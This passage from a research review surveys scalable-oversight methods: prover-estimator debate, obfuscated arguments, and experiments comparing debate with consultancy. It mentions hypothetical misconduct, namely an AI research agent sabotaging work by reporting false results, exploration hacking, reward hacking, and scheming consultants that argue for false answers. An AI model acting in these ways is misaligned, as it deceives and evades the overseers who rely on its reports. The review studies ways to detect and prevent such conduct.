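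### A single critic has the same problem

A critic who comments once on the 1,000-step argument also has to find the false step. Saunders and colleagues relied on the fact that a judge can check a reported flaw more easily than find one, but someone must still report it. A critic who guesses has a 1 in 1,000 chance of naming the right step. Halving the argument over ten rounds of debate leaves the judge less to check but doesn't make the flaw easier to find. If Bob guesses, his chance of choosing the right half in all ten rounds is 1 in 1,024.

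The critic is better off when there is a short argument for the true answer. For example, a computer can run a quick test to prove that a large number is not prime without finding its factors. If a proposer claims that the number is prime and lists 1,000 ranges that supposedly contain no factor, the critic can ignore the list and show the judge the test result. Obfuscation is a more serious obstacle to both critique and debate when the honest argument is also long.

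### Prover-estimator debate

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, proposed a game in which Bob does not have to find the flaw. Alice, the prover, breaks the problem into sub-claims. Bob, the estimator, says how likely each one is to be true, and Alice has to show where his estimates are wrong. The game goes as follows:

1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes. The computer draws an answer at random using Bob's probability, and Alice receives a small reward if it matches hers.
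2. Alice says whether Bob's estimate is too high, too low or about right. She then breaks the claim into a few sub-claims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the sub-claims, including how likely they are to be true together.
4. The computer draws a set of true and false sub-claims from Bob's probabilities and works out whether the main claim would hold. Alice gains if the result differs from Bob's earlier estimate in the direction she predicted, and loses if it differs in the other direction. Bob's reward is the opposite of hers.
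5. Alice chooses one sub-claim, and the players repeat steps 2 to 4 on it.
6. When they reach a sub-claim simple enough for a person, human judgment replaces Bob's probabilities in the comparison.

Suppose Bob gives the main claim a 30% chance of being true, but his probabilities for the sub-claims imply 70%. If Alice says that 30% is too low, she gains, on average, 0.4 times the weight of that round.

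Later rounds have larger weights so that if Bob gives false estimates for several rounds and then switches to true ones, Alice gains more from the switch than she lost before it. With three layers of sub-claims and a weight that grows fourfold each time, the rounds count for 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the human judgment counts in full. The opening reward is at most 1/256.

When Alice and Bob apply the game to the obfuscated argument, with all 1,000 steps in one layer for simplicity, Bob says that the main claim is false and that exactly one step is wrong. He considers every step equally likely to be the wrong one, so he gives each a 99.9% chance of being true. These estimates are consistent, so Alice gains nothing from comparing them.

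Alice must now pick a step and say how Bob has misjudged it. If she says that 99.9% is too low, she gains 0.001 when the step is true and loses 0.999 when it is false. She can't find the false step either, so she picks it once in 1,000 tries and breaks even on average. Bob has beaten the argument without knowing where the mistake is. If Alice had given the true answer at the start, she would have received the opening reward.

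### Why the guarantee needs stability

A dishonest debater can also use the same estimates effectively against a true argument. Suppose all 1,000 steps are correct and Bob dishonestly repeats his claim that one is wrong. Alice can win by picking any step, but her reward is only 0.001. A developer would need a very large number of debates to distinguish that reward from zero.

Alice does better with an argument that tolerates errors, such as the earlier one in which 66 of 99 papers supported her conclusion. If Bob insists that the conclusion is false, his estimates must put the average chance of error in those 66 papers at about 26%. Alice then picks a paper she knows is sound and gains about 0.26.

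Brown-Cohen and colleagues measure this fragility with *ρ*, which *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* also uses. In a *ρ*-stable breakdown, if each sub-claim is wrong with probability at most *ε*, the answer to the main claim changes with probability at most *ρε*. The 66 papers give a *ρ* of about 4, while the single layer of 1,000 necessary steps has a *ρ* of 1,000. Rearranging the steps as ten layers of pairs does not help, because each layer has a *ρ* of 2, which compounds to 1,024 over the ten layers.

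The main theorem guarantees that if Alice knows the answers to all her sub-claims and her argument is *ρ*-stable with *d* layers, she earns at least 1/*ρ*^(*d*+1) on average, whatever Bob does. It also guarantees that for any strategy Alice might use, there is a Bob with comparable computing power who can limit what she gains by lying, whether or not her argument is stable. The game therefore rejects unstable arguments, including true ones that have no stable version.

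An early version of the paper defined stability incorrectly, which led to an error in the main theorem. The 2026 revision corrects it. In comments on the protocol, Irving has stressed that Alice must know the answers to her sub-claims. Without this requirement, one could rewrite a problem as polynomials and produce a lot of artificial evidence that makes any argument look stable.

That requirement limits how much the protocol can help with the original problem. A model may be able to answer a question correctly from experience, as a physicist can, without being able to judge every sub-claim in an explanation that a layperson could follow.

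Training may also fail to produce the Bob in the theorem. The proof constructs him by repeatedly correcting his estimates against the truth, which nobody has in practice. Each sub-claim added to a round also multiplies the computation he needs by roughly eight, so Alice can offer only a few at a time.

### An attempt to train it

In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou (2026) trained language models to play a version of this game using QuALITY, a set of multiple-choice questions about long passages. Each debate started from the claim that a particular answer was correct. The prover and estimator began as copies of a one-billion-parameter Llama model and were then trained separately. Stronger models, GPT-5 mini and Gemini Flash 2.0, stood in for the human judge, judging the final sub-claims by majority vote over repeated checks.

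The estimator trained at every iteration to minimise its Brier score, the average squared difference between its probabilities and the truth. Always answering 50% would give a score of 0.25. The prover trained every fifth iteration and was rewarded for finding sub-claims that the estimator had misjudged and for breakdowns that led to correct answers. A penalty discouraged it from moving far from the original model. This departs from the theory, in which Bob's reward is the opposite of Alice's.

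Neither model learned much. The estimator's Brier score fluctuated without steadily improving, and its accuracy stayed around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its behaviour barely changed from the original model's. In a sample debate from a model with three billion parameters, the sub-claims drifted from the claims they were meant to support, and the estimator gave probabilities near 50% even though it could read the passage. A model with eight billion parameters did no better in 120 iterations, which took four days.

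Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a structural mismatch between the game's incentives and how models learn, and argue that scale alone does not explain it, but their results do not establish this. The prover hardly changed, so the results do not show where the incentives lead, and poor sub-claims and noisy verdicts could have prevented learning under many other rules. The models were also very small by current standards. Guan and Hou describe ordinary debate and direct answering as baselines but report no accuracy figures for either.

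The experiment provides even less evidence about obfuscation. Guan and Hou kept the debates shallow to save computing power and did not measure obfuscation, as they acknowledge. Before anyone can test whether the protocol defeats hidden flaws, the models must be able to break a claim into relevant parts and estimate the probability of each, which these models could not do reliably.

### What a safety case would require

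A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) worked out what debate would have to achieve to support such a case. Their example is an AI agent that does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research by reporting false results. The agent works in an isolated data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back a paper, then the developers reset the data centre.

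The sketch depends on debate training making the agent's answers correct except in a small, known fraction of cases. Answering honestly must be the best strategy for both debaters, and models with realistic computing power must be able to learn it. The developer must also show that the agent is not exploration hacking (avoiding certain strategies during training so that training does not reinforce them).

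Nobody can check the agent's hardest answers directly, so Buhl and colleagues compare debate with a hypothetical procedure that expands every argument and counterargument and asks a judge about each one. The developer must show that debate gives nearly the same results as this procedure, and that the procedure's results are true. An obfuscated argument makes the first claim fail, because a debate that follows one path would probably miss the false step that would lead the full procedure to reject the argument.

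The second link can also fail. Alice might define a term differently in two sub-claims, so that each sub-claim is true but the conclusion is false. Cross-examination can catch this, but prover-estimator debate does not. The two methods address different weaknesses, and Buhl and colleagues hope later protocols will combine them.

Debate would guarantee only a low error rate, so the sketch applies only where a few errors cannot cause a disaster. If the agent takes 1,000 actions in a run and 0.1% of them are bad, the developer would expect one bad action, which is tolerable only if effective sabotage requires many more. Continued training during use is meant to keep the error rate from rising. The final paper would also have to pass several separate debates.

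Buhl and colleagues leave the evidence for stability blank in their diagram and say that the overall argument "is not strong with current techniques". In their account, stability matters more for usefulness than for safety, because the protocol returns no answer when stability fails. If most conclusions in AI research depend on fragile arguments, the agent could defend few of its results.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) criticises alignment safety cases more generally for departing from practice in safety-critical industries. Engineers there use a safety case throughout a system's life to find and reduce hazards, whereas much of the alignment work uses one to justify deploying a finished system. The criticism only partly applies to Buhl and colleagues, who wrote their sketch to identify missing research before such a system existed.

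Researchers also disagree about whether anyone could meet such demanding requirements. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a longtime writer on AI risk, debated scalable oversight with Geoffrey Irving in August 2026. According to *Transcript*, a record of the exchange by gustaf (2026), Yudkowsky expects "superalignment", the alignment of AI systems far more capable than people, to be beyond current human institutions or anything close to them. Irving indicated that he strongly disagreed. A proof about AI debate cannot settle their dispute, because institutions would still have to train the models properly and obtain reliable human judgments.

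Irving has separately called for more debate experiments with people and for datasets designed to probe obfuscated arguments. According to Irving, the scalable oversight experiments that followed the original work lacked the power to detect the problem, so their failure to find it is only weak evidence that it is rare.

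## How experiments compare oversight methods

The proofs assume that the honest side plays well and that the judge seldom errs. Experiments make neither assumption and measure how often an actual judge reaches the right verdict.

A typical experiment uses a stronger model, a weaker judge and questions whose answers the experimenters know. The stronger model argues about the same questions under each method, and the experimenters compare the judge's verdicts with the correct answers. In their 2024 study, Kenton and colleagues took 128 questions from each of nine sets, which covered reading, mathematics, logic, science and images. They usually paired the correct answer with a wrong one picked at random. The study took about five million model calls.

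Experimenters can weaken the judge by hiding evidence from it, using a smaller model or taking away its tools. Sudhir, Kaunismaa and Panickssery (2025), in *A Benchmark for Scalable Oversight Mechanisms*, gave a calculator to some debaters but never to the judge. In their 2026 experiments, Kenton and colleagues weakened one judge by switching off its private reasoning and limiting its reply to fewer than fifty words.

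Elasky and colleagues measured the ability gap between debater and judge by having each solve the problems alone. On a set of grid puzzles, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%. For one debater-judge pair on programming problems, the figures were 73.7% and 65.2%. The wider gap better represents a person supervising a system that can do things the person cannot.

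### Three targets

A claim that debate works can refer to the judge's accuracy, the trained model's accuracy, or the advantage of honesty. The judge's accuracy matters most when a developer acts on the verdicts directly. When the verdicts serve as training rewards, the trained model's accuracy matters more. The advantage of honesty is the extra reward a model gets for arguing for the truth instead of a falsehood, and it indicates whether training is likely to encourage honesty.

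*Research update RL on debate games shows proposal accuracy* found that the proposer's answers improved during training even though the critic learned to mislead the judge with spurious objections. However, Arcadia Alignment worries that on questions that are hard to verify, models will become more compelling faster than they become more accurate.

### How the baseline changes the result

Suppose a consultant wins the judge over 80% of the time, whether or not its answer is right. If the experimenter assigns its side at random, the judge's accuracy is

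0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 50%.

Now let the same consultant choose its side, and suppose it chooses correctly 85% of the time. The judge's accuracy becomes

0.85 × 0.8 + 0.15 × 0.2 = 71%.

If a debate judge is 75% accurate, that is 25 points higher than in assigned consultancy and 4 points higher than in open consultancy, where the consultant chooses which answer to defend. The judge is no better at telling truth from falsehood in open consultancy than in assigned consultancy, and is more accurate only because the consultant usually chooses the right answer. A judge who always accepted the consultant's choice would provide no oversight but would be 85% accurate, 10 points higher than the debate judge.

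With these numbers, open consultancy does better than debate if the consultant is right more than about 92% of the time. For trusting the consultant outright, the threshold is 75%. Debate therefore compares less favorably the more truthful the model is, although a developer needs oversight most on the questions where the model is wrong.

Consultants that choose their side are often right. In the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, the consultant's own answer was correct on 88% of questions about a text that only it could read, 84% of questions with no hidden text, and 71% of questions with images. After Roger queried their first results for open consultancy, Kenton and colleagues found that a bug had made them use the weak judge's answer instead of the consultant's to decide which side the consultant would have chosen. Correcting this raised weak judges' accuracy in open consultancy above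 their accuracy in debate, to roughly that of the strong model answering alone.

Even within a single study, debate's lead can vary widely depending on the method it is compared with. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024) reports that human judges were 88% accurate with debate, 78% with assigned consultancy and 60% with no help. Debate therefore led consultancy by 10 percentage points and no help by 28. Model judges were 76%, 54% and 48% accurate in the same three conditions, so debate led consultancy by 22 points and no help by 28.

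The baseline also depends on the judge's instructions. When Elasky and colleagues gave one judge a simpler prompt, its consultancy score rose while its debate score hardly changed, so debate's lead fell from 14.0 points to 7.3.

### What the judge knows and expects

Any method has little to offer a judge who can already answer most of the questions, and a judge who is too weak may be unable to use the arguments. Kenton and colleagues found both problems in 2024 on questions where no text was hidden from the judge. Debate did worse than direct judgment for their weakest judge, Gemma 7B, and for Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself. They considered two judges of intermediate strength the most informative, and for these debate had a small advantage or none.

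The judge's expectations about the speaker also affect the comparison. In a talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, Julian Michael, who led the 2023 study that introduced consultancy, described an earlier model judge that believed a lone consultant about 90% of the time. If experimenters assign the consultant's side at random, such a judge will be about 50% accurate however good the arguments are. Part of debate's lead over consultancy could then come from the judge trusting consultants too readily. To address this, Michael and colleagues trained a calibrated judge, one whose stated confidence matches how often it is right. Debate was still the only method they tested in which stronger debaters made the judge significantly more accurate.

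### Choosing questions and assigning positions

If each question has one right and one wrong answer, a judge who guesses scores 50% on average. This baseline makes results easy to compare, but the format guarantees that one debater can defend the right answer. When models write their own answers, both may be wrong.

Elasky and Nakasako ran into this problem in an earlier study, in which both debaters could choose their own positions on coding and reasoning tasks. When both were wrong, judges tended to endorse whatever sounded plausible, and reading the debate made them more likely to do so. Debate did worse than consultancy in 11 of 16 conditions. In a later study with Goyal, they replaced the rival solution with a critic that assesses the proposer's answer, and debate helped the more capable pairs of models. The two studies also used different models and tasks, so the new design may not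 fully explain the difference in results.

Researchers can also select questions by how the models answer them. In *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight*, Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2026) compared debate with a cooperative discussion only on questions where two consultants disagreed and one of them was right. This focuses the test on cases where a judge could benefit, but leaves out every question on which the consultants make the same mistake. If the consultants disagree in this way on a fifth of all questions, a method that raises accuracy by 10 points on those questions raises it by only 2 points overall.

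Assigning positions creates a different difficulty, because a model assigned a wrong answer has to lie convincingly. *NYU Code Debates Update/Postmortem* describes a project in which people with no programming experience judged arguments about what a piece of code would output. The researchers dropped the project mainly because they could not get models such as GPT-4 Turbo and Claude 3 Opus to argue well for wrong answers to easy questions. If a model lies badly when told to, an experiment will overstate how well the judge would cope with a model that had learned to lie.

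### Equal budgets

Debate usually requires more computation than consultancy and gives the judge more to read. A fair comparison should test whether consultancy would do as well with the same amount of computation and reading.

Elasky and colleagues tested whether a second, independent consultant could help the judge as much as a critic on programming problems. Adding the consultant raised the judge's score by about 2 points for their stronger pair of models, which could easily be chance, and lowered it by almost 6 for a weaker pair. The second consultant therefore did not replace the critic. They did not run this control on the grid puzzles, where they also reported gains from debate.

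Experiments can't easily equalise everything at once. Even when judges read equal amounts under both methods, as in the 2023 experiments by Michael and colleagues, they may need longer to compare two conflicting arguments than to read one argument of the same total length. Human judges' time is often the scarcest resource. The experiments with human judges in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* took more than a thousand hours of judging.

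Comparing the efficiency of oversight methods requires measuring both accuracy and judging time. Suppose that judging a single critique takes 4 minutes and gives 72% accuracy, while judging a full debate takes 12 minutes and gives 75%. Debate is more accurate per question, but three people could each judge the critique in the same total time. If their errors were independent, their majority verdict would be right about 81% of the time. Their errors would probably not be fully independent, since one misleading critique could fool all three.

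In training, the budget also includes the computation used to update the model. In 2026, Kenton and colleagues trained debate with a quarter of the baseline's learning rate to keep training stable, and only half of each batch trained the proposer to write solutions. Debate therefore needed more steps to reach its best accuracy. Kenton and colleagues compared the methods at their best accuracy, not after equal amounts of computation.

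### Measuring the judge's verdicts

When a judge labels a proposer's answers as correct or incorrect, there are four possible outcomes. A true positive (TP) is a correct answer that the judge accepts, and a true negative (TN) is an incorrect answer that it rejects. A false positive (FP) is an incorrect answer that it accepts, and a false negative (FN) is a correct answer that it rejects. The usual measures combine these counts in different ways:

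- Accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN)
- F1 for correct answers = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)
- F1 for incorrect answers = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)
- Macro-F1 = the average of the two F1 scores
- Matthews correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]
- Youden's J = TP / (TP + FN) + TN / (TN + FP) − 1

Matthews correlation and Youden's J both run from −1 to 1, and both are 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth. (If a judge gives the same verdict every time, the Matthews formula divides zero by zero, and researchers conventionally record 0.)

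The table applies these measures to three invented judges. Each one assesses the same 100 answers, of which 85 are correct.

| Judge | Accuracy | Macro-F1 | Matthews correlation | Youden's J |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts every answer | 85% | 0.46 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts 80% of answers, right or wrong | 71% | 0.50 | 0 | 0 |
| Accepts 70 of the 85 correct answers and rejects 10 of the 15 incorrect ones | 80% | 0.69 | 0.40 | 0.49 |

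The judge who accepts every answer has the highest *accuracy*, although only the third judge can tell correct answers from incorrect ones. The second judge, from the open consultancy example, gets its 71% accuracy entirely from the consultant. Accuracy also doesn't distinguish between accepting wrong answers and rejecting right ones. In training, the first mistake rewards the model for flawed work, while the second only withholds a reward.

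*Macro-F1* gives equal weight to correct and incorrect answers, regardless of which are more common. Elasky and colleagues chose it because judges in consultancy tend to agree with the consultant. In one of their pairs, the judge agreed every time and was 60.8% accurate, but its macro-F1 was only 0.378.

Julian Michael questioned this choice in a comment on their work, because macro-F1 favours judges whose verdicts are more evenly split. In the table, the second judge scores higher than the first, even though its verdicts carry no more information. Debate could raise macro-F1 in the same way if it merely made judges reject more answers at random.

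Elasky and colleagues replied by calculating what a random judge would score with the same acceptance rates. For their stronger pair on programming problems, it would score 0.498 in debate and 0.487 in consultancy. That difference is about 1 point, and they had observed 14, so the change in acceptance rate explains little of the gain. Youden's J also favoured debate in all five pairings where they had reported an improvement. The same verdicts gave a smaller gain in plain accuracy, 7.6 points, because most of the proposer's answers were correct and debate helped mainly with the incorrect ones.

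In 2026, Kenton and colleagues used the Matthews correlation and counted a fall in it during training as evidence of reward hacking. The measure uses true and false positives and negatives, so a judge cannot score well by favouring one verdict. However, it treats false positives and false negatives alike, and it changes with the share of correct answers. For example, a judge who recognises 80% of correct answers and 80% of incorrect ones has a correlation of 0.60 when half the answers are correct, but only 0.41 when 90% are.

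A proposer that improves in training can therefore lower the judge's correlation without misleading the judge. The effect would have been small in these experiments. If the share of correct answers rose from 65% to 75%, this judge's correlation would fall only from 0.58 to 0.54. The effect also cannot explain why, in training without a critic, the correlation kept falling after the model's answers began to get worse, because a falling share of correct answers would have raised the correlation.

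### Measuring the trained model

The simplest measure of a trained model is its accuracy on new questions. To express an improvement relative to what was possible, researchers calculate the performance gap recovered:

(method − baseline) / (ceiling − baseline)

In the 2026 experiments by Kenton and colleagues, a baseline model trained on the judge's verdicts with no critic reached 72.63% accuracy. Debate training reached 74.74%, and training with the correct answers, which served as the ceiling, reached 77.30%. Debate therefore recovered 2.11 of the 4.67 points between the baseline and the ceiling, or 45%.

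The percentage doesn't show how small the gap is, and it is sensitive to errors in the ceiling, which came from a single training run. If the ceiling had been 75.85%, the lower end of its 95% interval, the same 2.11 points would have counted as 66%. Kenton and colleagues also acknowledge that they treated several answers to the same question as independent, which made them overconfident that debate's best accuracy was really higher.

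Finding each run's best point also required the correct answers. A developer without those answers would not know when to stop training, so it matters whether accuracy stays high after that point. Kenton and colleagues consider this more important than the small difference between the peaks, but the performance gap recovered does not measure it.

Their accuracy measure also checks only the final answer. A model can reach the right number by faulty reasoning and still count as correct.

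### Measuring the payoff to honesty

Sudhir and colleagues argue that judge accuracy is the wrong way to compare oversight methods. They imagine a method called OpenTrust, in which a model chooses an answer and the judge always believes it. On a sample of school mathematics problems, Claude 3.5 Sonnet chose to argue for the correct answer more than 90% of the time, so OpenTrust would score over 90% even though it involves no oversight.

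Their alternative is the agent score difference. The experimenter runs the method twice on each question, once with the model arguing for the true answer and once with it arguing for the false one. If *p* is the probability the judge gives the true answer in the first run, and *q* is the probability it gives the false answer in the second, then

agent score difference = log *p* − log *q*.

If the judge believes an honest model with probability 0.8 and a lying one with probability 0.6, the difference is log 0.8 − log 0.6, or about 0.29. The two probabilities don't have to add up to 1, because they come from separate runs. Under OpenTrust, both probabilities are 1, so the difference is zero and honesty gives the model no advantage.

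The score difference removes the ambiguity in the consultancy example. The consultant convinces the judge 80% of the time with either answer, so its score difference is zero regardless of who chooses the answer it defends. If the honest debater wins 75% of the time in the debate example, the difference is log 0.75 − log 0.25, or about 1.10. These calculations treat win rates as the judge's probabilities, but the contrast between debate and consultancy would be similar if the judge stated probabilities directly.

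Sudhir and colleagues tested the measure on 100 school mathematics problems with GPT-4o mini as the judge. They replaced the logarithms with Brier scores, which stay finite when a probability is zero. Their formula then reduces to 2(*p* − *q*), with a maximum of 2.

| Method | Agent score difference |
|---|---|
| Debate, four versions | 1.37 to 1.42 |
| Direct judgment | 1.24 |
| One argument, no questions from the judge | 1.23 |
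| Consultancy, four versions | 0.28 to 0.37 |

Direct judgment has a score because a model could be rewarded for agreeing with what the judge already believes. This reward favors honesty as long as the judge is usually right, but it cannot teach the model anything the judge does not know.

Debate's lead over direct judgment is modest, corresponding to a rise in the judge's average probability for the true answer from about 81% to about 85%. Consultancy, in which the judge could ask questions, rewarded honesty much less than having the judge read one argument and decide. Sudhir and colleagues suggest that the conversation made the judge easier to manipulate. The experiment used only one small judge and 100 easy problems, which is not enough to establish a general pattern.

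The score can also help predict which side a model would choose. Sudhir and colleagues assume that the chance of arguing for the truth is *e*^(*D*/*β*) / (1 + *e*^(*D*/*β*)), where *D* is the score difference and a higher *β* means the model responds less to incentives. With *β* equal to 1, a score difference of 1.4 gives an 80% chance of arguing for the truth, and 0.33 gives 58%. The formula is a compromise between assigning sides at random and assuming that the model will stay as honest as it is now, but nobody knows the right value of *β*.

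The average score difference can be high even if lying scores better than telling the truth on some questions. Suppose *p* − *q* is 0.8 on 95 questions and −0.8 on the other five. The average is 0.72, but a model that learned to recognise the five would score higher by lying on them. Sudhir and colleagues therefore recommend that future work also look at the worst cases. Their experiment, like any that assigns positions, also relies on current models being able to imitate a skilled liar.

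### Should the consultant choose its side?

Roger argues for open consultancy by comparing the model's best arguments for the correct and incorrect answers. According to *Open consultancy*, assigned consultancy can do better than chance only if the argument for the correct answer is more convincing. Under the same condition, a consultant trained to be as convincing as possible will choose the correct answer every time, so the developer can use its choice as the final answer without asking the judge.

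Roger argues that training a single consultant could even beat debate when the judge is unreliable. Suppose the correct argument is slightly more convincing on average, but the judge's impressions are so noisy that it wins only 56% of direct comparisons. The judge of a debate would then be right 56% of the time. A consultant that cannot predict the noise would learn over many rounds that the correct argument scores better on average, and would always make it.

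This example assumes that reading two arguments side by side does not change how convincing either one is. Akbir Khan, first author on *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, rejected that assumption. In a debate, making one side more credible makes the other less credible, which is not true of separate consultancies. If the false argument is more convincing, a scheming consultant that chooses its side will always argue for the false answer, while one assigned a side at random will sometimes argue for the true answer.

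Roger accepted that debate would probably work better for very capable models, but thought only experiments could show when this begins to matter. In a later comment on the 2024 study by Kenton and colleagues, Roger described open consultancy, which cannot catch a model's own mistakes, as a way to extract what the model believes.

Another commenter on *Open consultancy*, who had worked on consultancy experiments, defended random assignment as a research tool. A judge who knows that a model is right 90% of the time can reach 90% accuracy by deferring to it, which leaves little room to see what the supervision adds. Random assignment shows the added information because the judge starts from even odds. The commenter also argued that open consultancy should be compared with open debate, in which the model defends the answer it considers most likely to win. Roger agreed that random assignment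 makes sense as a "debugging baseline", though not as the best available alternative to debate.

The disagreement returned in 2026, when Julian Michael objected in a comment that Elasky and colleagues' debates were not adversarial. Michael accepted that open consultancy seemed the more realistic baseline, but argued that without adversarial models, research on scalable oversight only compares ways of arranging helpful ones.

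Elasky and colleagues replied that open consultancy is the natural baseline for a cooperative game like theirs, and proposed rewards for training models to play it. When the proposer and critic disagree, one gains and the other loses. When they agree, both lose if they are wrong and get nothing if they are right. But without ground truth, the judge would have to spot a shared error with no opposing argument to help.

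Michael's objection is right about safety claims, because a method that works only when the model is trying to help gives no protection against a model that isn't. But a developer choosing between methods today also needs to know whether debate improves on asking a mostly honest model, and experiments with assigned consultancy can't show this. Reporting the judge's accuracy separately for right and wrong answers meets both needs, because readers can then work out the result for a model of any level of honesty. Kenton and colleagues reported accuracy this way in 2024. Their judges did slightly worse in open debate than in open consultancy when the stronger model had chosen the right answer, and much better when it had chosen the wrong one.

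Roger has proposed an experiment to test the central assumption directly. Researchers would train a consultant to be as convincing as possible, let it choose its side, and see whether it ever learns to defend answers it believes are false. In a stricter version, they would also give the consultant a very small reward for being wrong. If it still argued for the truth, the judge's verdicts would be creating an incentive for honesty, and the result would not depend on the model having started out honest.

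## Debates in which the judge cannot see the evidence

Many debate experiments give the debaters a text or an image that the judge cannot see. Irving and colleagues chose this design in 2018 because most AI systems were then weaker than people. Since they could not build debaters that reasoned better than the judge, they gave the debaters information the judge lacked.

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) includes an example of what an opponent can contribute. In a science-fiction story, an alien ship carries off a group of people, and the question is what the ship's main concern is. The correct answer is delivering them unharmed to its masters, and an incorrect one is delivering them unharmed to bounty hunters. A consultant defending the incorrect answer could quote the ship's remark that its masters will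 be displeased if the passengers arrive damaged, and add that bounty hunters want captives in good condition. The quotation is genuine, but a judge who cannot read the story doesn't know what the consultant left out. In a debate, the opponent can quote another line, in which the masters "merely wish to question and examine you".

The judge can also learn from an opponent's failure to produce a quotation. A debater may say that the story never mentions bounty hunters. No short quotation can prove this, but one could disprove it, so the judge has some reason to believe the claim if the opponent doesn't quote such a passage. In consultancy, which has no opponent, the judge would have to take the claim on trust.

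These debates require evidence that the debaters cannot fake. Irving and colleagues argue that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin. In most experiments with hidden texts, software therefore checks each quotation against the source and shows the judge whether it is genuine.

### The pixel test

The 2018 digit experiment was the first test of this design. The judge had learned to recognise digits from a few random pixels, and the debaters chose which pixels it saw. Debate helped even when the judge saw four pixels instead of six. The judge named the right digit 48.2% of the time with random pixels, while the honest debater won on 85.2% of images. The honest debater's win rate fell to 59.7% when its opponent did not have to commit to a false digit in advance.

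Successful lies mostly involved the digits 8 and 9. For example, the liar could easily pass off a 5 as an 8. The debaters could reveal only pixels that belonged to the digit, so the honest debater could not point to a gap where an 8 would have a line.

Irving and colleagues compared debate to showing the judge random pixels, but not to having a single program choose all the pixels. Their result shows that well-chosen evidence helps a weak judge, but it doesn't show how much of the benefit came from having an opponent.

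### Debates between people

The first experiments with hidden texts and human judges found no benefit from debate. *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi et al., 2022) used stories of about 5,000 words from QuALITY. Professional writers argued for a correct or an incorrect answer and picked up to three excerpts in support. The judges, 194 crowdworkers, had 90 seconds with the story, too little time to read it. Some also saw the excerpts for both answers, and others saw both the excerpts and the arguments. Judges did worst with the story alone and best with the story and the excerpts, and adding the arguments did not help.

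Parrish and colleagues suspected that debate might need replies, because the original writers had not seen each other's work. In the two-turn study, they hired writers to rebut the original arguments and gave 16 selected judges up to five minutes for each decision. Judges who saw arguments and rebuttals were right 72.2% of the time and wrong 20.7%, compared with 74.8% and 17.5% for judges who saw only excerpts. Judges abstained on the rest. When the scoring rewarded them for abstaining unless they were at least 75% sure, the error rates were almost equal, at 13.3% and 13.7%. The arguments had no statistically significant effect under either scoring rule.

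In both studies, the closest comparison was with judges who saw excerpts chosen to support each answer but no arguments. This comparison tests whether arguments add anything once both sides have picked their evidence.

In 2023, Michael and colleagues obtained the first positive result by hiding the entire story from the judge. Most of their debaters belonged to New York University's debate team. The judge could ask questions and decide when to stop, but lost points for every extra round. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 assigned consultancies, a difference that was narrowly statistically significant (*p* = 0.04). Debates averaged 2.7 rounds, compared with 4.0 for consultancies.

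The judges' mistakes support the idea that a lone consultant can withhold evidence. Dishonest consultants deceived the judge 40% of the time. In 52% of the consultancies that ended in a wrong verdict, the judge had failed to get key evidence from the consultant. By contrast, in 46% of the debates that ended in a wrong verdict, the honest debater had overlooked useful evidence, and in 25% the judge had stopped after one round, before either side could reply.

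The comparison was not perfectly controlled. Michael and colleagues began collecting debates in February 2023 but developed the consultancy baseline only in June, and the mix of debaters changed in between. They reran their analysis with partial controls to check whether this affected the results.

They also tried GPT-4 as the expert and found no advantage for debate, with judges 78% accurate in debate and 80% in consultancy. GPT-4 was a poor debater, and about 35% of the material it quoted in debates repeated earlier quotations, compared with 3% for people. It also argued poorly for wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time when it did so and only 74% when it argued for the right answer.

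### Debates between models

The following year, *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* reported an advantage for debate with model debaters, which Michael and colleagues had not found. Its best debaters were copies of GPT-4 Turbo. At each turn, the model wrote 16 versions of its argument, and another model picked the one a judge would find most persuasive. Human judges who read fixed transcripts were 10 points more accurate with debate than with consultancy (*p* = 0.001). Letting judges question the debaters did not make them more accurate. Verdicts given with high confidence were more often right. Judges reported at least 75% confidence on 65% of the questions, and they were right on 94% of those.

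The study's most important result for training is that more persuasive debaters made the judge more accurate, while more persuasive consultants made the judge less accurate. The researchers made 20 debaters of different strength by varying the model and how hard they selected its arguments, then rated the debaters by their wins against one another, without using the correct answers. Greater skill helped debaters more when they were defending the right answer. The researchers suggest that the models used as consultants had already learned to argue well for correct answers, so selecting for persuasiveness mainly improved their arguments for incorrect ones.

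This result is encouraging for training models to win debates. But the models had been trained to be honest, and selecting among 16 drafts is much weaker optimisation than training.

Kenton and colleagues then tested how far the result extended by having Gemini 1.5 Pro argue nine sets of questions before four judges. In three sets, the debaters had a text that the judge could not see. In five others, the judge saw everything the debaters saw, and in the last, everyone saw the same image. Debate did better than assigned consultancy on all nine sets, but it compared much less favourably with direct judgment.

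| Judge | Debate against direct judgment, text hidden | Debate against direct judgment, no text hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 7B | No better | Worse |
| GPT-3.5 | Better | Slightly better (*p* = 0.037) |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | Better | No significant difference (*p* = 0.1) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Better | Worse |

On the questions with images, which only Gemini 1.5 Pro could judge, debate and direct judgment did not differ significantly. On the questions with hidden texts, every judge did best when it could read the text.

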